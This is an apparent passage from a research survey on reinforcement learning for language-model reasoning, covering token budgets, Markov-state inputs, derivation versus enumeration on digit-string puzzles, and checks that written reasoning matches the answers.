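Setlur and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On Countdown, models trained with budgets of about 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving when they had 8 to 16 times as many. On multiplication of long numbers, where the base model seldom checked its work, 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most 2%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on solutions that included checks, extra tokens helped with multiplication too.

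Reinforcement learning can encourage such chains of attempts and checks through the *negative gradient*, the part of each update that comes from wrong answers. It makes every token of a wrong answer less likely, including the token that ends it. Part of the probability that the ending token loses goes to tokens that continue the answer, for example with another check. In Countdown, removing this part of the update stopped the number of attempts and the length of the answers from growing, and accuracy suffered. In a simplified simulation, the full update increased the average length from 15 steps to 45. In GRPO, the negative gradient has this effect only if at least one answer in the group is correct.

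The training budget matters as well. A model trained on easy mathematics problems with 4,000 tokens did best at that limit, but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000. Training had punished every answer that needed more room, so the model learned to stop early. A budget of 16,000 made learning harder, and that model did worse at 16,000 tokens than one trained with 8,000. Setlur and colleagues therefore increase difficulty and budget together. For each new stage, they choose the smallest reasonable budget B that satisfies

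accuracy with 2B tokens ≤ 1.2 × accuracy with B tokens.

In Countdown, the model first trained on puzzles with three and four numbers, with a budget of 256 tokens. It was then tested on seven-number puzzles at several budgets, and the rule selected 1,024 tokens for the second stage of training, on seven-number puzzles. This approach beat increasing the budget alone.

The measurement between the two training stages also controls for token budget, on puzzles 1.75 times as large as those the model had trained on. Accuracy on these seven-number puzzles levelled off at about four times the training budget, so a shortage of tokens does not explain most of the remaining failures. The final seven-number results do not test the model on larger puzzles than it trained on, because the second stage included puzzles of that size.

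The researchers also used e3 to train Qwen3-1.7B, with a budget of 8,000 tokens for easy mathematics problems and then 16,000 for harder ones. The model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its largest training budget.

| Model | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.5% | 65.2% | 22.2% | 54.9% |
| After e3 | 43.8% | 67.2% | 24.7% | 56.1% |

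e3's gain at pass@1 on AIME is substantial, but its gain at pass@32 is less than one problem, since AIME 2025 has only 30. This is weak evidence that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. e3 does show that a model can learn to use more tokens than it had in training, and when such a model fails at a larger size, the failure is more informative than that of a model that stops early.

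### Giving the current position instead of the history

Su and colleagues gave existing models the current position and all earlier moves. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, trained models with different versions of this input. A *Markov state*, such as a partly filled Sudoku grid, contains everything about the current situation that is relevant to the next choice. One group of models saw only the starting position and the moves so far, another saw only the current state, and a third saw the current state and the full history of states and moves.

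The puzzles were 9 × 9 Sudokus with six blanks, Sokoban levels that take at least 6 to 10 moves, and 5 × 5 Futoshiki, in which the solver fills a grid with numbers that obey "greater than" signs between cells. After brief supervised training, the models were trained with GRPO and rewarded only for solving the puzzle. They were also tested on harder puzzles, which usually take more moves. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, first at the training difficulty and then on the harder puzzles.

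| Input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position and moves | 93.5% → 69.2% | 2.3% → 0% | 0.1% → 0% |
| Current state only | 97.1% → 77.8% | 76.1% → 31.6% | 75.0% → 42.6% |
| Current state and history | 91.1% → 71.2% | 57.4% → 30.2% | 44.4% → 16.9% |

In Sokoban and Futoshiki, the model learned almost nothing until it could see the current state. Removing the history then raised accuracy further. Yuan and Xie explain that without the state, a model has to learn separately that different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They illustrate this with a combination lock that needs ten correct choices in a row and resets after a wrong one. A small network that saw its current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps, while one that saw only its past actions still failed after 800,000.

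The results on harder Futoshiki puzzles are the strongest evidence that training extended what a model could do. Before reinforcement learning, the model that saw only the current state failed in all 12,800 attempts. Afterwards, it succeeded in 42.6% of attempts.

It is less clear whether seeing the state helps a model keep more of its accuracy on puzzles harder than those it trained on. Testing this requires a model that also learned the puzzle without seeing the state, and there are only two such cases. Qwen3-4B kept 74% of its Sudoku accuracy on the harder puzzles without the state and 80% with the state alone. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 61.3% to 24.9% in Futoshiki without the state and from 79.8% to 28.3% with it, so it kept a smaller share with the state. Most of the benefit on harder puzzles seems to come from learning the training puzzles better.

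The models also had to give each move without written reasoning. Yuan and Xie required this because Qwen3 otherwise predicted future boards in its reasoning and tried to solve the whole puzzle at once. An ordinary reasoning model can write the board down, so it would probably gain less from being given the state.

Supplying the state can introduce new slips. In the tests, a separate language model predicted the board after each move, and one wrong prediction could cause errors in every later choice. Using predicted boards instead of true ones made little difference. The version with state and history scored 91.1%, 57.4% and 44.4% with predicted boards, and 89.1%, 58.2% and 44.2% with true ones.

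### Controls for a drop at larger sizes

When accuracy falls on larger puzzles, the researcher can check for each possible cause in this order, starting with the checks that change the task least.

1. Raise the token budget until doubling it hardly changes accuracy. If accuracy rises a lot, the original limit caused part of the drop. If it doesn't, the model may still be ending its answers too early.
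2. Count the answers that reached the limit at each size, and separately those that the model left unfinished. Leaving these answers out of the score is not a fair correction, because the finished ones are likely to come from easier instances.
3. Score single steps. A program can find the first error in each answer, and the model can also continue from a correct partial solution. If the error rate per step is the same at every size and predicts the overall accuracy, slips are enough to explain the drop. A rising error rate points to trouble with tracking the position or to a change of method.
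4. Supply the current state after every step, once with the history and once without. If the model now succeeds, it could choose the right steps but had lost track of the position. If it still fails where mistakes can be undone, it probably lacks a rule that works from any position. An unfamiliar input format can also cause failure, so the same test has to work on small instances first.
5. Allow a program as the answer and run it on instances of many sizes. A program that solves them all shows that the model can state a general algorithm, even if it cannot carry out every step itself. The puzzle should have unfamiliar rules, so that the model cannot copy a program it remembers. If the program works only on small instances, neither slips in execution nor the length of the solution can be the reason.

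## Checking whether the method of solution changes with size

A model can solve small puzzles by a sound method and switch to a worse one on large puzzles. Accuracy alone does not reveal the switch, because it falls in the same way when the sound method stops working. Suppose a model works out the answer on a share d of the puzzles at some size and guesses on the rest. Then

accuracy = d × (accuracy when deriving) + (1 − d) × (accuracy when guessing).

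In an invented example, a model derives its answer on 85% of small puzzles but only 40% of large ones, and guesses on the rest. Derivation is 95% accurate on small puzzles and 80% on large ones, while guessing is 60% accurate on small puzzles and never works on large ones. Overall accuracy then falls from 90% to 32%. If the model had kept deriving on 85% of the large puzzles, it would have scored 68%, so 36 of the 58 lost points come from the change of method. A researcher has to look at the written solutions at each size to find this out.

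### A puzzle with two visible methods

Pang and Wang designed a puzzle in which the method is easy to see. The model gets an output y and the code of a function f that turns one string of digits into another. It has to find several different inputs x for which f(x) = y. In the nested-function puzzles of Yuan and colleagues, the model has to find the output instead.

One of the functions replaces each digit with its difference from the next digit, ignoring the sign, and compares the last digit with the first. The input 0142 gives 1322. To find inputs that give 1322 by *derivation*, a solver notes that the digits must move by 1, 3, 2 and 2, each time up or down, and return to the first digit. The moves cancel only if the 1 and the 3 go one way and both 2s go the other. Starting from 0 and going up first gives 0142, and starting from 1 gives 1253.

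In *enumeration*, a solver writes down a complete input, such as 0000, computes its output, and tries another input if the output isn't 1322. Of the 10,000 four-digit inputs, 12 work, so a random guess succeeds about once in 833 attempts. With the two-digit output 22, 16 of the 100 inputs work, and six guesses are usually enough to find one. Enumeration is therefore a size-bound heuristic. Each extra digit multiplies the number of possible inputs by ten but only doubles the number of up-and-down combinations.

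Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 18 functions of this *many-to-one* kind, where several inputs can give the same output. Outputs had 4 to 6 digits, and the model had to find two inputs within 8,192 tokens. The score gave partial credit for each distinct correct input and penalised surplus answers. All the tests used functions that were not in training.

| Test | Output length | Answers required | Functions |
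|---|---|---|---|
| Training difficulty | 4–6 digits | 2 | Same kind as in training |
| More answers | 4–6 digits | 3–6 | Same kind |
| Longer outputs | 6–10 digits | 2 | Same kind |
| Longer outputs and more answers | 6–10 digits | 3–6 | Same kind |
| Length change | Varies | Varies | Input one digit longer or shorter than output |

### Accuracy and method on the harder tests

At training difficulty, the model scored about 90% and used derivation in 85% of its answers. It still scored above 80% when it had to find more answers. On the other three tests, it used derivation less than half the time, and its score fell to 6% with length-changing functions. In most failures, the model looped, trying inputs until it ran out of tokens. Doubling the token limit would only let it make twice as many guesses, which a researcher who only counted cut-off answers might miss.

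The 6% score does not measure the effect of size, because the length-changing functions differ in kind from those in training and most also use arithmetic modulo 5. Pang and Wang's example from this test has a nine-digit output and requires three answers, so the test may also make the puzzles larger. The test with longer outputs gives the cleanest evidence about size, because it changes only the number of digits. It shows that longer strings alone can make the model stop using derivation. The size ratio is at most 10/6, or 1.67, and six-digit outputs are within the training range.

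The effect also depends on the functions. When Pang and Wang repeated the experiment with another set of many-to-one functions, which were easier for the model, longer outputs and extra answers did much less harm.

The model probably kept using enumeration after training because it was sometimes rewarded for doing so. If 85% of the answers at training difficulty used derivation and the average score was about 90%, the other 15% of answers contributed at least 5 points to that average. The answers that used enumeration therefore averaged at least a third of the full score.

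### Adding puzzles that guessing can't solve

As a remedy, Pang and Wang made half of the training puzzles *bijective*, meaning that every output comes from exactly one input, which the model has to give. One such function reverses the string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. For the output 4821, subtracting 1 from each digit gives 3710, and reversing that gives 0173. Working this out takes two short steps, while a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

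At training difficulty, Mixed, the model trained on this mixture, scored about the same as Mono, the original model. On the harder tests, Mixed used derivation much more often than Mono and scored higher. Pang and Wang trained each model three times and compared the results on length-changing functions.

| Run | Mono: derivation | Mono: accuracy | Mixed: derivation | Mixed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
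| Main | 48.0% | 6.0% | 91.6% | 25.2% |
| Second | 46.0% | 5.7% | 95.1% | 21.6% |
| Third | 50.8% | 4.1% | 93.2% | 18.3% |
| Average | 48.3% | 5.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The choice of method explains only part of this improvement. Mono's derivations scored at most 11% on average, even if all of its credit came from them. Mixed used derivation 93.3% of the time, so at that rate it would have scored about 10%, less than half of its actual score. Its derivations must also have been more accurate than Mono's, unless Mono happened to use derivation mainly on the harder puzzles. Mixed still lost almost four fifths of the available credit, although it nearly always used derivation.

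Greater variety in training doesn't explain the improvement, since adding more many-to-one functions instead of bijective ones did not help. The bijective puzzles were also not consistently harder, since Mixed soon caught up with Mono in training reward. Cutting the token limit to 5,000 also made derivation more common, as did forbidding certain digits at certain positions in the input. Both changes make guessing less likely to succeed. Mixed was still the most accurate model overall.

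A model trained on three bijective puzzles for every many-to-one puzzle used derivation most often, but the model trained on equal numbers of each was the most accurate. Pang and Wang examined 128 harder puzzles on which models trained with different mixtures disagreed. The model with the most bijective training carried out its method incorrectly on 32.8% of them, compared with 24.2% for the equal-mixture model. It also gave too few answers on 11.7%, perhaps because most of its training puzzles had required only one.

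One of these errors involves a function that keeps a running total of the digits, drops the tens, and outputs the last digit of the total's square after each digit. For the output 119641, the squares of the totals have to end in 1, 1, 9, 6, 4 and 1. The totals 1, 1, 3, 4, 2 and 1 work and give the input 102189. The model began this derivation correctly but stopped halfway, writing that it would solve for the later totals "similarly", and then gave 102864 and 926844. Both produce the first three digits of the output correctly but get the fourth wrong.

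### Information gained per step

Pang and Wang explain the advantage of derivation by how much each step narrows the search. The information a solver needs, in bits, is

D = log₂(number of possible inputs / number of correct inputs).

For 1322, D is log₂(10,000/12), or about 9.7 bits. Working out that the first two digits differ by 1 leaves 18 of the 100 possible pairs, a gain of about 2.5 bits. Rejecting one complete guess leaves 9,999 of the 10,000 inputs, a gain of 0.00014 bits. When a larger puzzle requires more bits, a model that rejects guesses one at a time runs out of tokens before one that works out relations between digits.

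The reward depends only on the final answer, but training can still favour more informative steps. Pang and Wang prove that, on average, a standard form of reinforcement learning credits each token with the change it makes to the probability of eventual success. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but when groups are large, its average update points in the same direction as the standard method's. Steps that rule out many wrong inputs therefore tend to become more likely. This effect is stronger for bijective puzzles, because they have only one correct input, so guessing hardly ever succeeds.

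This account explains why training favours derivation and why enumeration fails on larger puzzles, but not why Mono stops using derivation on the puzzles where it needs it most. Mono never trained on outputs of more than six digits, so no reward directly shaped its choice of method on longer outputs.

Pang and Wang also used a simple classifier to predict the choice of method from the models' internal activations. The classifier did better than a control before Mono had written any reasoning, but only after Mixed had begun to analyse the function. Pang and Wang suggest that Mono may start with a method already selected, without considering the problem.

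Another possibility is that Mono responds to the length of the output, which it has already read at that point. The control keeps the function and the test set the same, but the length still varies from 6 to 10 digits within a set. Plotting the share of derivation against the exact length would help distinguish these explanations.

### Limits of the strategy labels

Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, sorted the solutions by method. Its labels matched Pang and Wang's own on 96 of 100 randomly chosen solutions, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 48% to 93%.

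A bigger problem is that the published figures count loops, answers that repeat themselves without progress, as enumeration. The judge had a separate label for loops and was instructed to use it even for an answer that begins with a valid derivation, if the model then spends most of its tokens repeating itself. Some of the apparent switch to enumeration could therefore come from answers in which the model chose the right method, derivation, but failed to carry it out.

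The main results also come from a single base model. Pang and Wang rejected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because it reached only 27.1% at training difficulty, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct because it reached 97.8% after just 20 training steps. Because they selected a model that could learn the puzzle but still had room to change, their results do not show how common this kind of collapse is.

Much larger models also behave differently on harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) used keywords to count changes of strategy in mathematical reasoning. From the easiest to the hardest level, the rate rose from 1.04 to 3.00 changes per 1,000 tokens for GLM 5.1 and from 1.16 to 1.81 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model could be switching aimlessly or sensibly trying alternatives, so the count does not show a collapse.

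Even a correct label describes only the written reasoning, which may not be what produces the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks. They cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how likely the model was to give the same final answer. If the probability hardly changes, the answer does not depend much on the missing text. In 19 of the tasks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model depended less on its written reasoning after reinforcement learning than before.

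In a matrix puzzle, accuracy could improve while the written steps shrank to a vague plan. In Countdown, the model came to depend more on its reasoning. A researcher therefore has to check, for each puzzle, whether the model relies on its written reasoning before treating the written solution as evidence of the method.

### Right answers without the matching procedure

A model's answers can also improve without an improvement in the solutions that should support them. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) used two puzzles that have well-known algorithms and one correct solution per instance.

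In *activity scheduling*, the model has to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible. The standard method sorts the activities by finishing time and takes each one that starts after the last chosen one has ended.

| Activity | Begins | Finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | 11:30 |
| 2 | 08:00 | 09:30 |
| 3 | 11:00 | 12:30 |
| 4 | 09:00 | 10:30 |
| 5 | 12:00 | 13:30 |

In this invented example, the order by finishing time is 2, 4, 1, 3, 5. The method takes 2, skips 4 because it starts before 2 ends, takes 1, skips 3 and takes 5. The full solution is 2, 1, 5, and the short answer is 3, the count of items taken.

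In the *longest increasing subsequence* puzzle, the model has to pick as many numbers as possible from a list so that they increase from left to right. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is 335, 452, 606, and the short answer is its length, 3. A standard algorithm finds the longest increasing sequence that ends at each position.

Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, rewarding either the number alone or the exact list. They sampled 256 answers to each test puzzle and checked whether the most common number and the most common list were correct.

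| Puzzle | Model | Number correct | List correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Before training | 24% | 0.4% |
| Scheduling | Rewarded for the number | 68% | 34% |
| Scheduling | Rewarded for the list | 74% | 72% |
| Increasing subsequence | Rewarded for the number | 58% | 8% |
| Increasing subsequence | Rewarded for the list | 63% | 42% |

In the subsequence puzzle, the model rewarded for the number usually got it right but rarely found the subsequence itself. It also soon stopped writing out its reasoning. A small reward for the right format kept the answers long, but nearly all of them contained Python code that the model never worked through. Long answers are therefore not good evidence that a model is following an algorithm.

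Rewarding the list closed most of the gap in scheduling, but the written steps still did not match the standard method. The model often began with a list of activities it presented as sorted, but only 2% of its answers contained a complete, correctly sorted list. Alam and Rastogi conclude that this sorting step does not reliably determine the schedule.

The low figure does not prove that the model lacks a sound method. A solver can repeatedly look for the next activity to finish without writing out the full order. The program that extracted the sorted lists also failed on up to 16% of the trained models' answers.

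The experiment varied problem size from 5 to 16 activities or numbers, and the training and test puzzles had different lengths. But Alam and Rastogi do not state which lengths they held out, and their scores combine all the test lengths. The test sets contain 23% and 21% of the puzzles, about the share that three of the twelve lengths would supply. If these were the three longest, the size ratio would be at most 16/13, or 1.23. The results show that answers and procedures do not always match, but not whether mismatches become more common as the puzzles grow.

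Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured this at each size, although without reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on worked solutions to generated arithmetic problems with up to 15 operations. A program then checked every step of the model's solutions, including whether the model used the right quantities from the problem.

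| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with valid steps | Share of correct answers with invalid steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

Accuracy overstated how often the model solved the larger problems by a valid derivation, and more so as the problems grew. Luck could account for some of the difference. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. At 23 operations, the model reached the right answer in about 30% of the cases where it lacked valid steps, so luck at that rate would explain about half of these successes.

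At 23 operations, about half of the invalid solutions that led to a correct answer had correct format and arithmetic. The program found their errors only by comparing the solutions with the original problem. Usually, a step had used the wrong quantities.

### What to record at each size

- The method, at every exact size instead of one average for all the larger puzzles. The researcher should label the opening of the solution separately from the rest, so that a derivation that later gets stuck still counts as derivation. A sample of labels needs checking by hand at each size, because a judge that is reliable on short solutions may be less so on long ones.
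- Accuracy for each method. If derivation stays accurate but becomes rarer, the choice of method is the likelier problem. If it stays common but becomes less accurate, the problem lies in carrying it out. This comparison can mislead if the model keeps derivation for the easier instances, so it works best on instances that are otherwise similar.
- Cut-off answers, divided into those that were still making progress and those that were repeating themselves. More tokens could help with the progressing answers but would be of little use in a loop.
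- Agreement between the steps and the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks over judgements of plausibility. A program should compare each step with the puzzle as well as with the step before it. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that RLVR made solutions to school mathematics problems more coherent from one step to the next, which does not make them valid as a whole.
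- Other features of the puzzle that could affect the method. In Countdown, for example, Park and colleagues found that the shape of the expression predicted difficulty better than the number of operands.

### When the model has a method but doesn't use it

If a model switches methods on larger puzzles, a low score on them doesn't show how far the original method extends. Mono could derive the inverses of unfamiliar functions at training difficulty, but with longer outputs it often enumerated instead. At least some of its failures on longer outputs may therefore have happened because it didn't use a procedure it already had.

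Giving the model the first steps of a solution, as Qu proposed, can test this directly if those steps set up the derivation without doing the difficult part. If the model then finishes a large puzzle correctly, it had a usable procedure but had failed to select it. If it still fails, it may lack the procedure at that size or be unable to carry it out. Mixed nearly always used derivation on length-changing functions but still scored only about 22%, which suggests that lacking the procedure or being unable to carry it out was a large part of the problem.

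Adding puzzles that the weaker method can't solve may help a model that already has a better one. *Select and Improve* shows that models with only one method can stop improving. Its models first copied solutions to chains of two to five arithmetic operations. Some learned only to work forwards from the starting value, some only to undo the operations from the result, and others learned both. Reinforcement learning on chains of six to nine operations then brought the forward-only models to about 60% and the backward-only models to about 50%, where they levelled off. The models that had learned both methods did better, because training could teach them to choose the one that suited the problem.
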